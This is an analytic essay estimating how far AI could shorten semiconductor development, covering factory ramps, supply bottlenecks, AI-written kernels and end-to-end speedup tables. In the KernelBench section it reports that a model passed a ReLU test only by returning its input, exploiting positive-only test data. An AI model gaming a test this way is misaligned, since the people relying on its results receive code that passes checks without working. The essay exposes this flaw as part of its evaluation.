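Chipmakers already use AI to classify defects on wafers. In *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026), a Micron manager sees a "huge difference" between the company's new machine-learning system for this task and its older one, but gives no figures. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* (2026) reports that, according to TSMC, yield has improved faster on N2 than it did on N3, even though nanosheets are harder to make. TSMC was also bringing five N2 factories into production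 within a year. More factories produce more data, so the faster improvement isn't necessarily due to AI.

### Reusing tools or waiting for new ones

A foundry can skip most of the construction if the new device can be made with tools it already has. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips. It's also building new 3-nanometer factories, and *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026) lists their planned production dates as early 2027 in Taiwan, late 2027 in Arizona and 2028 in Japan. But each converted tool reduces capacity for 5-nanometer chips, which still brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

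Production is harder to ramp up when a device needs a new kind of machine. Suppose a factory needs 20 of them and the toolmaker has room to build four at a time. If each takes 22 weeks, as an EUV machine has, the last four arrive after 110 weeks. Cutting the build time to 15.5 weeks would reduce the total to 77.5 weeks, more than seven months sooner. Doubling the toolmaker's space instead would reduce it to 66 weeks, because the machines could be built in three batches. The foundry can't run the process at full volume until the machines arrive, even if AI has already found the right recipe.

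New materials can cause similar delays. A supplier has to produce them in bulk at high purity, and the foundry may have to set aside machines for them to avoid contaminating other products. A device made from familiar materials, such as ferroelectric hafnium oxide, therefore has a large advantage in the ramp over one that needs an unfamiliar metal.

Even a new version of a familiar machine can take time to win customers. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that Samsung and TSMC committed to High NA, ASML's next generation of EUV machines, only in the third quarter of 2026. High NA machines print finer patterns with the same kind of light, so they are a much smaller change than a wholly new tool would be.

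### What AI has achieved in factories

McKinsey puts the typical gain in equipment throughput from AI on the factory floor at 3 to 5 percent. A factory that makes 5,000 processors a month would take 20 months to fill an order for 100,000. With 5 percent more throughput, it would take about 19. The time saved could be smaller if AI speeds up machines that weren't the bottleneck.

McKinsey also says that AI can cut machine downtime by 30 percent, or about 15 hours per failure, by checking whether a repaired machine is ready to return to production. This implies that a failure normally stops a machine for about 50 hours. If a machine failed once a month, saving 15 hours would give it about 2 percent more running time, consistent with a modest gain in throughput.

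The largest saving in calendar time may come from reviews of production changes. When engineers want to change a production step, a review board first asks for test wafers and studies the results. McKinsey says the process takes nine to 12 months and that AI can cut it by up to 20 percent, or about two months, partly by using earlier changes to suggest how many wafers to test. But a foundry reviews many changes at once, so saving two months on one review won't necessarily shorten the ramp by two months.

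These estimates come from McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI and gives few details of how it measured them. They are still small compared with the claims for circuit design, which makes them easier to believe. Better scheduling might add to the gains. Yeganeh and colleagues raised throughput in their factory simulations, but they write that reinforcement learning has made limited practical progress in this field. One difficulty is that the effect of sending a wafer to a particular machine may not be clear until thousands of decisions later.

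### Why faster masks don't make faster wafers

Some manufacturing software has become much faster. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, an Nvidia executive claims that simulations of devices and process steps have been sped up 20 to 100 times. Graphics processors can also speed up the calculations of how to distort a mask so that it prints the right shapes.

Suppose these calculations take two weeks for a new set of masks. Running them 40 to 60 times faster would cut that to about six to eight hours, saving almost two weeks per set. A mask maker would still have to write and inspect the masks. The foundry would use the same masks for every wafer in the ramp, so the saving would not grow with the number of wafers, and each wafer would spend as long in the factory as before.

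A respin needs new masks, so calculating mask shapes faster might bring the corrected chip up to two weeks sooner. Engineers could also use the extra computing power to calculate the shapes more accurately, which might raise the yield.

### Finished chips that have to wait

The number of processors in service is the smallest of four quantities:

- working processors;
- memory stacks divided by the number that each processor needs;
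- processors that the packaging lines can handle;
- available power divided by the power that each processor needs.

Suppose a foundry supplies 100,000 working processors and the packaging lines can handle 80,000. Each processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and memory makers supply 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 processors. The data center has 60 megawatts of power, and each processor uses 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, so only 60,000 can run. If AI doubled the yield, the foundry would supply 200,000 working processors, but the data center could still run only 60,000.

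Packaging, which joins the processor and its memory, was a bottleneck in 2026. Wei said in July TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth," and he even welcomed a competing packaging technology.

Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* reported in June that ordinary working memory, flash and high-bandwidth memory were also in short supply, which had pushed up prices. Forecasts from the industry association SEMI suggest that memory may remain scarce. According to EMSNow, SEMI expects the capacity of memory factories to grow by only 2.4 percent, from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Capacity for advanced processes is growing by 14 percent a year, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*. However, memory makers are moving to newer processes that store more on each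 wafer, so the supply of memory should grow faster than the number of wafers.

The evidence on power is mixed. Thubron lists it among the shortages. But Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarizes TSMC's view, given on its January 2026 call, that the largest cloud companies had planned their power five or six years ahead and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck. Six months later, Wei said TSMC was checking the progress of its customers' data centers, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. Large cloud companies may have enough power for now, but a company that planned later could receive chips before it has a place to run them.

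### Robots and much larger budgets

The best argument for using robots to build factories is the shortage of workers. Blaschitz says a large factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. The midpoint, 35 million hours, equals about 10,000 people working full time for 20 months. Exyte cites a forecast that more than 60,000 chip design and manufacturing jobs in the United States will stay unfilled until 2030, and expects the country to need a similar number of factory construction workers. Robots that could do much of the construction, day and night, might let American builders match Taiwan's 20 months, which is 1.9 times as fast as they build now.

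But Taiwan's builders already achieve that with human crews, so robots might bring a much smaller gain there. Robots also wouldn't shorten permit reviews, which Thubron says have delayed TSMC's expansion in Arizona. Exyte expects robotic equipment to ease labor shortages but doesn't estimate how much time it would save. Modern factories already use automated systems to carry wafers between machines, and robots can't speed up the growth of films on those wafers.

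Investment has a stronger record of increasing supply. At the height of the Covid-era chip boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand. It then invested in extra capacity that it could switch on later, and Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* says that capacity is now coming into use. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and is building 13 factories in Taiwan. Together, the factories will supply a large order sooner, even though each may take as long to build as before.

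A foundry could also start earlier by putting up the factory building while engineers were still testing the new device, and ordering most of the tools later. According to Blaschitz, a large factory costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion. Building early would therefore take construction off the critical path for perhaps a quarter of the factory's full cost. If the device failed, the foundry could use the building for another process.

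TSMC CEO C.C. Wei argues that spending more can't shorten the time it takes to bring a chip into production on a new process. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, he says customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, and another one or two to qualify it and ramp it up. He has an interest in discouraging rivals with large budgets, but ASML's long queue for EUV machines supports his argument. A company that decided in late 2026 to double its spending on these machines couldn't have received twice as many in 2027.

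Foundries also have good reason not to build all the capacity customers ask for. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth," because every company expects to win a large share of the same market. The forecast for a new device would be even less certain because it has no sales record. AI might make it less risky to order tools early by predicting sooner whether the device will reach a good yield.

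### The speedup for the manufacturing ramp

The table divides the example path's two-year ramp into parts and lists only the months that each part adds to the critical path. These durations are judgments, based on the assumption that the foundry starts work on the factory before the chip qualifies.

| Part of the work | Old duration (months) | With low speedup | With high speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
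| Finishing the factory and installing tools | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Raising yield | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Securing memory and packaging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Installing powered racks | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| **Manufacturing ramp** | **24** | **22** | **16** |

The low case applies to a device that needs new materials or tools when memory and packaging are in short supply. AI improves schedules and finds some defects sooner, with gains close to McKinsey's. In the high case, the foundry converts existing tools, AI nearly halves the time needed to raise yield, and better forecasts let suppliers prepare memory and packaging earlier. Neither case includes larger budgets or robots that can do general construction work. If these eliminated all the remaining factory and rack work in the high case, eight months would be left, a threefold speedup.

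Nobody has shown that robots can do that work, and any speedup from larger budgets doesn't count as a gain from AI. The estimated speedup for the manufacturing ramp is therefore a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.

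## Software adoption and the decision to switch

Once the racks have power, engineers still have to move programs onto the new chips. AI has made much of the software for this far quicker to write. The operator must also decide whether moving production work is worth the cost and risk, which depends less on coding speed.

### What a new chip needs

Most AI developers build models in a framework such as PyTorch, a library of ready-made operations called operators. An operator might multiply matrices, sort a list or find the largest number in a list. For each operator, a new chip needs a kernel, a small program that carries out the operation on that chip. A compiler translates the kernels into the chip's instructions. Engineers also need a debugger to find why a kernel crashed and a profiler to see which parts of a program are slow.

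A single missing operator can delay a model's launch. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes advertising models that use more than 200 operators just to prepare their data. If a chip lacks one of them, Meta has to prepare the data on separate servers or postpone the launch. One model on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, had a latency limit of 100 milliseconds, and 99 percent of its requests finished within 97 milliseconds with the separate servers and within 61 without them.

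An expert needed two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, one person would need roughly eight to 31 years to write kernels for 200 operators, although simple ones would go faster.

Engineers must then check the results, which rarely match another chip's exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Engineers therefore have to decide how small a difference from a trusted chip's results is acceptable. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the existing software twice and used the difference between the two correct runs to set the limit for new kernels.

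### How well AI writes kernels

KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks that compares AI-written kernels for Nvidia chips with PyTorch's own. In early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026).

By mid-2026 some models nearly always wrote a correct kernel, but it was often slow. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five independent tries at each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved at least 96 percent of the tasks at every difficulty level. Under the benchmark's usual rules, its kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch.

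Under those rules, PyTorch ran without a common setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips, which made it look slow. The tests also used only positive numbers. The operator ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so GPT-5.5's version passed by returning its input and scored a 374-fold speedup. When Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on and added hidden tests, the model's average speedup fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch. However, the models had no chance to run a kernel and improve it.

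Oliaro and colleagues had five AI agents spend a total of 6,900 hours trying to write faster kernels than those in production software. Four of the agents produced kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast when tested outside a complete model. The researchers then installed each agent's best kernels in complete models, and 22 of the 110 sets ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures they could explain came from conflicts with the compiler or from input sizes that the earlier tests had not covered.

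After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the best agent's average speedup was 1.25. Large language models ran within 6 percent of their speed on the existing software. Amdahl's law is again part of the reason. If the new kernels replace code that takes up 20 percent of a model's running time, and are three times as fast as that code, the whole model runs only 1.15 times as fast.

How an agent organizes its work also mattered. Claude Code's kernels worked in six of the 11 models, even after the researchers removed the faulty ones. Kernels from KDA, which adds planning and review to the same Claude model, worked in all 11.

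Nvidia's kernels are hard to beat because engineers have spent years improving them. A new chip has no such kernels, so its first customers mainly need a complete set that works and runs reasonably fast.

### Porting to less familiar chips

Meta has tried to produce such a set automatically. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system that writes kernels for MTIA, runs them on the chip and uses the errors to correct them. Its language model gets PyTorch's short description of each operator and three worked examples. Over several runs, TritorX produced kernels that passed every test for 481 of 568 operators, with more than 20,000 tests in all. A run on 200 chips was 95 percent complete after two hours.

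TritorX saves a lot of labor, but it was designed to produce correct kernels rather than fast ones. It also covered only 80 to 87 percent of the operators in four complete models, so engineers would still have had to supply the rest.

KernelEvolve also makes kernels faster, and Meta uses it in production. It wrote correct versions of 160 operators for each of three types of chip, and Meta says it cut development time from weeks to hours. Public training data contains little about MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, so the system gives the language model stored information about it.

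Feedback from the compiler can matter more than what a model learned in training. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on writing kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips. The model passed 77.3 percent of 150 tasks when it had tools to compile, test and correct its code, but only 6 percent in a single attempt without them.

A new device may also require a different style of programming, which is harder for AI to learn. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on successive additions to Arm's processors. The older instructions work on a row of numbers at once, while the newest, SME2, can work on a two-dimensional tile. Relative to Arm's own expert kernels, three of the five models did less than half as well on SME2 as on the older instructions. In one matrix multiplication, Claude Opus 4.8 used the tiles and reached 94 percent of the expert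 kernel's speed, while two other models kept to the older style and reached 5 and 6 percent.

The comparison covered only six kernels on ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence of how a given accelerator would perform. But at least one model could adapt, so the difficulty may be temporary.

### Jalapeño's software

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with AI programmers in mind. According to OpenAI, communication between the chip's cores is explicit and their timing is predictable, which makes it easier for a model to divide up the work. Shan and colleagues write that programming is harder in one respect, because each core relies on fetching data early and it is difficult to predict whether the data will arrive in time. They think OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can find good solutions by trial and error.

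OpenAI's Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that kernel optimization began in May 2026, as the first chips came online. By late August the chip was running three publicly available models that OpenAI hadn't planned to support. The company says Codex helped bring them to high performance within two months.

One of the three, DeepSeek R1, uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels. Attention is the operation that relates the words in a text to one another. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote the missing kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, though people had been closely involved in this work early in the project. Some kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and the team tests them with correctness checks and a custom error-detection tool.

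For selected parts of another model, GPT-OSS, the AI-written code was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Under some conditions, Jalapeño's total output more than doubled in less than two weeks. The chip also matched the accuracy of Nvidia chips on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, which suggests that the faster code didn't make the models noticeably less accurate.

These are impressive results for three months with real chips. But OpenAI supplied the speed figures, and Shan and colleagues watched some tests in the laboratory but didn't run their full set. The tests used single requests, which strain the software less than long conversations do. Shan and colleagues nevertheless call the software "already proven," while OpenAI said the same day that it was still maturing the software and testing more models.

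Each new family of models will also need new kernels. Nobody knows how long OpenAI's engineers would have taken without AI, so the two months can't be used to calculate a speedup.

### Devices that need different models or algorithms

Jalapeño and Trainium do the same kind of arithmetic as an Nvidia chip, apart from differences in rounding, so a trained model can run on them once engineers have translated its kernels. An analog chip adds further errors, and engineers may have to train the model further to tolerate them.

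Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, list several causes, including noise in the inputs and the limited number of values a memory cell can hold. Retraining a whole model to cope with them can be expensive. Their cheaper method builds on low-rank adaptation, which keeps the model's original weights *W* and trains a small correction:

New weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

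If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could be 4,096 by 8 and *A* 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Li and colleagues found that reshaping the inputs to reduce errors made this training work better in simulations of noisy hardware.

*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) measured the remaining loss in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage. The model scored 78.9 percent on exact digital hardware and 76.2 percent on a simulated analog memory immediately after programming. At the highest noise level tested, it scored 67.7 percent. Some customers might accept the smaller loss in return for much lower energy use, but few would accept the larger one.

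AI can write the retraining code quickly, but the retraining itself still takes computing time, and customers with their own models would have to repeat it. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) is one example of research into avoiding retraining.

Probabilistic computers are further from ordinary hardware. They use p-bits, which switch randomly between 0 and 1 with odds that depend on other p-bits. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) explains that the only basic operation on such a machine is to redraw a p-bit at random given the state of the others, so programmers must rebuild a calculation out of random draws. The paper cites simulations in which some AI tasks used as little as a ten-thousandth or even a millionth of the energy a GPU would need. A saving that large could justify writing a lot of new software, but it still has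 to be demonstrated on a real machine.

One compromise is to give the new device only the part of the work that suits it. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. A probabilistic computer does the random sampling and a GPU runs the neural network, with data passing between them. If the GPU's part used 90 percent of the energy, even sampling that used no energy would save only 10 percent.

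*Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) avoids this limit by replacing the neural network with the natural motion of a physical system. So far the method has worked only in a digital simulation, on simple images of digits. AI might help researchers find better algorithms for such devices, but they can't schedule a discovery the way they would schedule the translation of 200 kernels.

### Starting before the chip arrives

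Much of this work can begin on a simulator, so it need not delay deployment. Hammond and colleagues ran TritorX on a simulator of a future MTIA chip, and in one run it produced working kernels for 73.1 percent of the operators. They reported the compiler failures and missing features they found to the chip's engineers. If engineers learn of a hardware problem before tape-out, they can fix it without a respin.

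Engineers can write the compiler, prepare numerical tests and retrain models with simulated noise before they have a chip. If the hardware changes later, AI might rewrite the affected code in hours instead of weeks.

Tuning for speed needs a more accurate simulator. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño comes within 5 percent of the real chip. That is accurate enough to find a kernel that takes twice as long as it should, but may not be enough to identify the faster of two kernels that differ by 3 percent. Engineers also need real hardware to find manufacturing faults and to test whole racks over long periods.

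### Why operators switch

Lower cost is one reason to switch. MTIA, a chip that serves recommendations to billions of people, costs Meta 44 percent less to own and run than GPUs, according to a figure Hammond and colleagues cite.

Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom taking a smaller profit than Nvidia. But they argue that low cost alone doesn't make a chip program succeed, because Meta's and Microsoft's have not, despite starting much earlier. Their claim about Meta seems to conflict with Meta's account of its MTIA chips, unless they meant only chips for large language models. In their tests, Jalapeño produced about as much output per dollar as Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, though Jalapeño doesn't yet use a technique that already helps Rubin.

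When chips are scarce, an operator may adopt one that is no cheaper than those it already uses. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs so much computing power that it will use Jalapeño alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, so other companies can't switch to it however good its software becomes.

Google adopted its first TPU for a similar reason, as it expected voice search to outgrow its data centers. It also controlled the chip and the programs that ran on it. An outside customer's model may fit a TPU less well. Shan and colleagues note that TPUs and Trainium use very large arithmetic units, which can sit partly idle unless the model has suitable dimensions or handles many requests at once.

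Customers must also trust the supplier to maintain its tools. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that Amazon offers no official way to add custom operators to a kernel for one of the processing engines in Trainium 2 and 3. Amazon's existing tool supports only older chips and is in maintenance mode. The researchers had to work out for themselves how Amazon's software loads code, and few companies would want to rely on such a workaround in production.

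AI tools for kernels mostly target Nvidia, according to *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). AMD is trying to close that gap, and the researchers have published 62,153 tested kernels in AMD's programming language to help train models.

Software that runs on several brands of chip makes a trial less of a commitment, because a company can try AMD, for example, and go back to Nvidia if the results disappoint. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes one attention kernel, written at IBM, that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Tuning and better integration took it from 19.7 to 105.9 percent of the best existing speed.

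Replacing chips that still work is the hardest case to justify. Suppose a data center has a fixed supply of power. Replacing its chips pays if

(*g* − 1) × *V* > (*P* + *M*) / *L*

Here *V* is the value of the work the old chips do each year, and *g* is how many times as much work the new chips can do with the same power. *P* is the price of the new chips, *M* is the cost of moving the software, and *L* is the number of years the new chips will run. The formula leaves out the resale value of the old chips.

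Let *V* be $300 million, *P* $400 million, *M* $50 million and *L* five years. The switch then costs $90 million a year. A 2 percent improvement adds only $6 million a year, and the new chips would have to be at least 30 percent better to pay for themselves. If AI cut the cost of moving the software to $5 million, the chips would still have to be 27 percent better.

Ho similarly told Tom's Hardware that he didn't want to tape out a chip only 2 percent better than the last, because "it's not worth it to change a fleet." An operator filling a new building has no old chips to replace, so it only has to compare a new chip with others it could buy. New devices are therefore likely to reach new data centers first.

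### The speedup for software adoption

The table divides the year of software adoption in the example path into parts. The durations are judgments based on the assumption that the work starts after the ramp, as in the original example.

| Part of the work | Old duration (months) | With low speedup | With high speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, framework and debugging tools | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kernels | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
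| Adapting models and checking accuracy | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Trials and moving production work | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Software adoption** | **12** | **9** | **3** |

In the low case, the device is analog and requires retraining and a style of programming that is new to AI. AI halves kernel development time, but the operator tests the device as cautiously as before. If the device needed an algorithm that didn't exist yet, a year might not be enough even with AI.

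In the high case, the chip is digital and existing models need only translation. Kernel work takes about two weeks. Meta's results make that plausible, although Jalapeño's team needed longer to reach high performance. AI also compares outputs and traces failures during the trials, but the operator still watches the chips under real traffic for six weeks.

If engineers used simulators and early chips to finish everything except the trials, only three months of work would remain after the ramp, and AI could save at most half of that. Without that early start, AI would speed up the software adoption stage by an estimated factor of 1.3 to 4.

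## Estimates of the end-to-end speedup and the objections to them

If the speedup of each stage in the example path falls within its estimated range, AI would cut the path from 15 years to between 5.8 and 11.8 years, an end-to-end speedup of about 1.3 to 2.6 times.

| Stage | Old duration (months) | Stage speedup | Low case (months) | Middle case (months) | High case (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
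| Discovery | 36 | 1.5–4 | 24 | 14.7 | 9 |
| Device design | 24 | 1.2–2.5 | 20 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Process integration | 48 | 1.2–2.5 | 40 | 27.7 | 19.2 |
| Circuit design | 24 | 1.5–4 | 16 | 9.8 | 6 |
| Validation | 12 | 1.1–1.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 24 | 1.1–1.5 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 16 |
| Software adoption | 12 | 1.3–4 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3 |
| **Total, before rounding** | **180** | | **142** | **98.8** | **69.9** |
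| **End-to-end speedup** | | | **1.27** | **1.82** | **2.58** |

The middle case uses the geometric mean of the low and high speedups, which for discovery is √(1.5 × 4), or about 2.4. In the middle case, the path takes 8.2 years.

These totals are illustrations, not forecasts, because the path is invented, the stage speedups are judgments, and the sum assumes the stages run one after another. Some overlap would make little difference. If engineers finished all the software work except the trials before the ramp ended, the old path would take 14.25 years and the middle one just under eight, a speedup of 1.79.

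The same properties of a device affect several of the seven stages at once, so the low and high totals are more likely than they would be if the stages were independent. A device made of familiar materials that behaves much like a transistor would be easier to integrate, design with and write software for. An analog device containing an unfamiliar metal would probably fall near the low end in almost every stage.

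The middle result is close to Applied Materials' target for its EPIC Center, which is to move from concept to commercialization 1.7 to 2 times faster. However, most of that speedup wouldn't come from AI, so the agreement only weakly supports an estimate about AI.

### Where the uncertainty is largest

The low and high cases differ by 72 months. Process integration accounts for 21 of those months, more than any other stage. Discovery accounts for 15, device design and circuit design for about ten each, software adoption and the ramp for about six each, and validation for less than four.

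If all the other stages stay at their middle values, moving process integration from its low speedup to its high one would shorten the path from 9.3 years to 7.5 and raise the end-to-end speedup from 1.62 to 1.99. Moving validation from its low speedup to its high one would raise the end-to-end speedup only from 1.78 to 1.85.

Process integration matters so much because it takes a long time and nobody has measured how many learning cycles AI saves when engineers fit a new device into a full process. The etching and dicing experiments each covered a single step. A foundry's records of how many cycles similar devices needed before and after its engineers adopted AI would narrow the estimate more than another circuit-design benchmark would.

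### The same AI at three starting points

The speedup also depends on how developed the hardware is at the start. The next table assumes that AI speeds up circuit design and software adoption tenfold, along with discovery and device design where the project still needs them. The other stages take as long as before. Tenfold is above all the estimated ranges, but using one number for every computer-heavy stage makes the starting points easy to compare.

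| Starting point | Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device yet | 15 | 7.8 | 1.92 |
| A demonstrated device that nobody has integrated | 10 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| A new chip on an existing process | 5 | 2.3 | 2.17 |

The new chip needs two years for circuit design and one year each for validation, ramp and software adoption. Its ramp is a year shorter than on the full path because the factory already runs the process. Two years is reasonable for the design, since the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that developing a chip can take two years and cost more than $100 million, partly because a change often forces engineers to redesign the whole chip.

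The demonstrated device gains least because it has already passed the laboratory stages, where AI would have helped, and still has to go through process integration. The tenfold speedups would also shrink its lead over a rival starting from scratch, from five years to six months.

The difference is smaller in the estimated ranges, where the middle-case speedup is 1.82 for the full path, 1.71 for the demonstrated device and 1.81 for the new chip. But the same part of the range may not suit all three. A chip on an existing process needs no new cell library and can usually run existing models, so it belongs near its high case, a speedup of 2.5. An unfamiliar device that still needs integration belongs nearer its low case, a speedup of 1.2.

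### Why silicon may gain more than its challengers

A new device has to beat the silicon chips on sale when it arrives. In the ten years that a demonstrated device used to need, a company could develop two silicon chips one after the other. With the tenfold speedups, the device needs 7.3 years, but each silicon chip takes only 2.3 years, so the company could develop three in that time.

Suppose each generation of silicon chips does 1.5 times as much work for the same cost as the one before. Silicon would then do 2.25 times as much work for the same cost as today after two generations, and almost 3.4 times as much after three. So although AI would bring the challenger to market almost three years sooner, the challenger would have to be much better to win customers.

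A gain of 1.5 times from design alone has a precedent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that operations per transistor per clock cycle rose by about 50 percent between Nvidia's A100 processor and the H100, launched about three years later. This was in addition to the gains from denser transistors and a faster clock. They expected such gains to shrink as designers use up the best ideas. Even a gain of only 1.3 times per chip would raise the challenger's target from 1.7 to 2.2 times today's performance.

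Sales of silicon chips also fund improvements to silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technology to a ladder on which each generation of transistors provided the money and experience to develop the next. A new device can't advance this way because nobody buys transistors that are both expensive and poor. Investors have to fund it until it can compete with the best silicon, and engineers learn little from customers in the meantime.

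Established manufacturers can cut prices too. In the second quarter of 2022, TSMC's gross margin was about 59 percent, so chips it sold for $100 cost about $41 to make. It could have halved the price and still covered that cost. A challenger whose only advantage was charging half as much might then have lost it.

Some of the work AI does for silicon would also help a new device. If the device behaves like a transistor, engineers could reuse much of the RTL, verification tests and kernels. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a successful challenger to start in a smaller market, or to borrow silicon's factories and tools, before competing directly. AI would help that kind of challenger more than it would help one that needs its own tools and software.

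### Published estimates

Wang has published the most detailed calculation, which covers an ordinary chip from specification to qualified die (the bare piece of silicon). His three scenarios span roughly 2027 to 2031, and all their inputs are hypothetical.

| Part of the work | Share of old time | Conservative speedup | Central speedup | Stretch speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
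| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| Tests of finished chips and qualification | 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| **Whole project** | **100%** | **1.16** | **1.47** | **2.00** |

The overall speedups account for an extra 3 percent of the original time, spent managing evidence and approving changes. Without it, the overall speedup in the stretch scenario would be 2.13x. For a reusable circuit block, which has no manufacturing stage of its own, the same stage speedups give overall speedups of 1.27x to 3.00x.

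Wang's scenarios end before the ramp and software adoption. On the example path, circuit design and validation together take three years, with an estimated combined speedup of 1.3 to 2.8 times. This range is more optimistic than Wang's, mainly because the factory run takes up a smaller share of the time than in Wang's scenarios and the high case assumes that AI cuts layout from five months to one. Wang's range is the better estimate for anyone who doubts that AI can shorten layout that much.

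Chen (2026), a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, makes a bolder forecast in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*. Chen thinks development cycles could fall to a third of today's length even if research spending stays flat. Many advanced chips would then take six to nine months, and simpler ones less. Chen reports that teams can now contain in days design problems that used to take weeks or even a quarter, and that the wait for some test chips is starting to fall from months toward days.

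A third of three years is 12 months, close to the 13 months that circuit design and validation take together in the high case. Six months is harder to believe if it includes validation, because the first factory run and the aging test take 4.5 months on the example path, which would leave six weeks for everything else. Nine months to tape-out is plausible, since OpenAI's Jalapeño took that long from the first RTL. Chen doesn't specify where the cycle begins and ends or give data from named projects. Chen also expects faster design to expose limits in production sooner.

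In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine how quickly AI could improve itself, partly by designing better chips to run on. They estimate that it takes about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into factories and make a stock of chips, and years to build new factories. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but producing as many of the new chips as there are AI chips already in use might take a year, based on how fast Nvidia's sales have grown.

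Those delays support the estimates' ranking of the stages, in which AI could shorten circuit design more than process integration or the production ramp. They don't give an overall speedup for a new device. Davidson and his colleagues note that basic materials science can take much longer to affect chips, but they think chip design and better manufacturing equipment contribute more to progress. On their view, AI could improve very quickly even if new devices didn't.

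Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a probability instead of a speedup. They put the chance that a technology superior to the transistor reaches global scale by 2043 at less than 1 percent. This is separate from the claim in their paper's title, which concerns AI able to do nearly all human work. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003

The 20 percent is the chance that somebody invents a mass-producible device by about 2035 that beats the transistor on both cost and energy. The 5 percent is the chance that such a device is more than ten times better, which they consider the minimum needed to displace silicon quickly. The 30 percent is the chance that manufacturers can then scale it up within five to 15 years.

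The result is only 0.3 percent mostly because of the tenfold requirement, though a device can do paid work in a data center with a much smaller advantage. Without that requirement, and with the other two numbers unchanged, the chance would be 6 percent. AI makes less difference. If it doubled both the chance of invention and the chance of scaling up, the result would rise only to 1.2 percent.

Development time alone wouldn't rule out deploying a new device by 2043. If discovery work began in late 2026 and the device succeeded, deployment would come in late 2041 on the original example path and in early 2035 in the middle case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that most devices won't succeed and that early forms of human-level AI would face "the same exact difficulties as us humans."

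### Whether a device can skip a stage

The combined estimate assumes, among other things, that every device has to pass through all seven stages. Some devices can pass through one of them very quickly. Engineers needed only a year to build a ferroelectric transistor in a factory that already used hafnium oxide. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' favorite candidate, the tunnel transistor, can share silicon's manufacturing process. It switches by letting electrons tunnel through an energy barrier, which could reduce its energy use.

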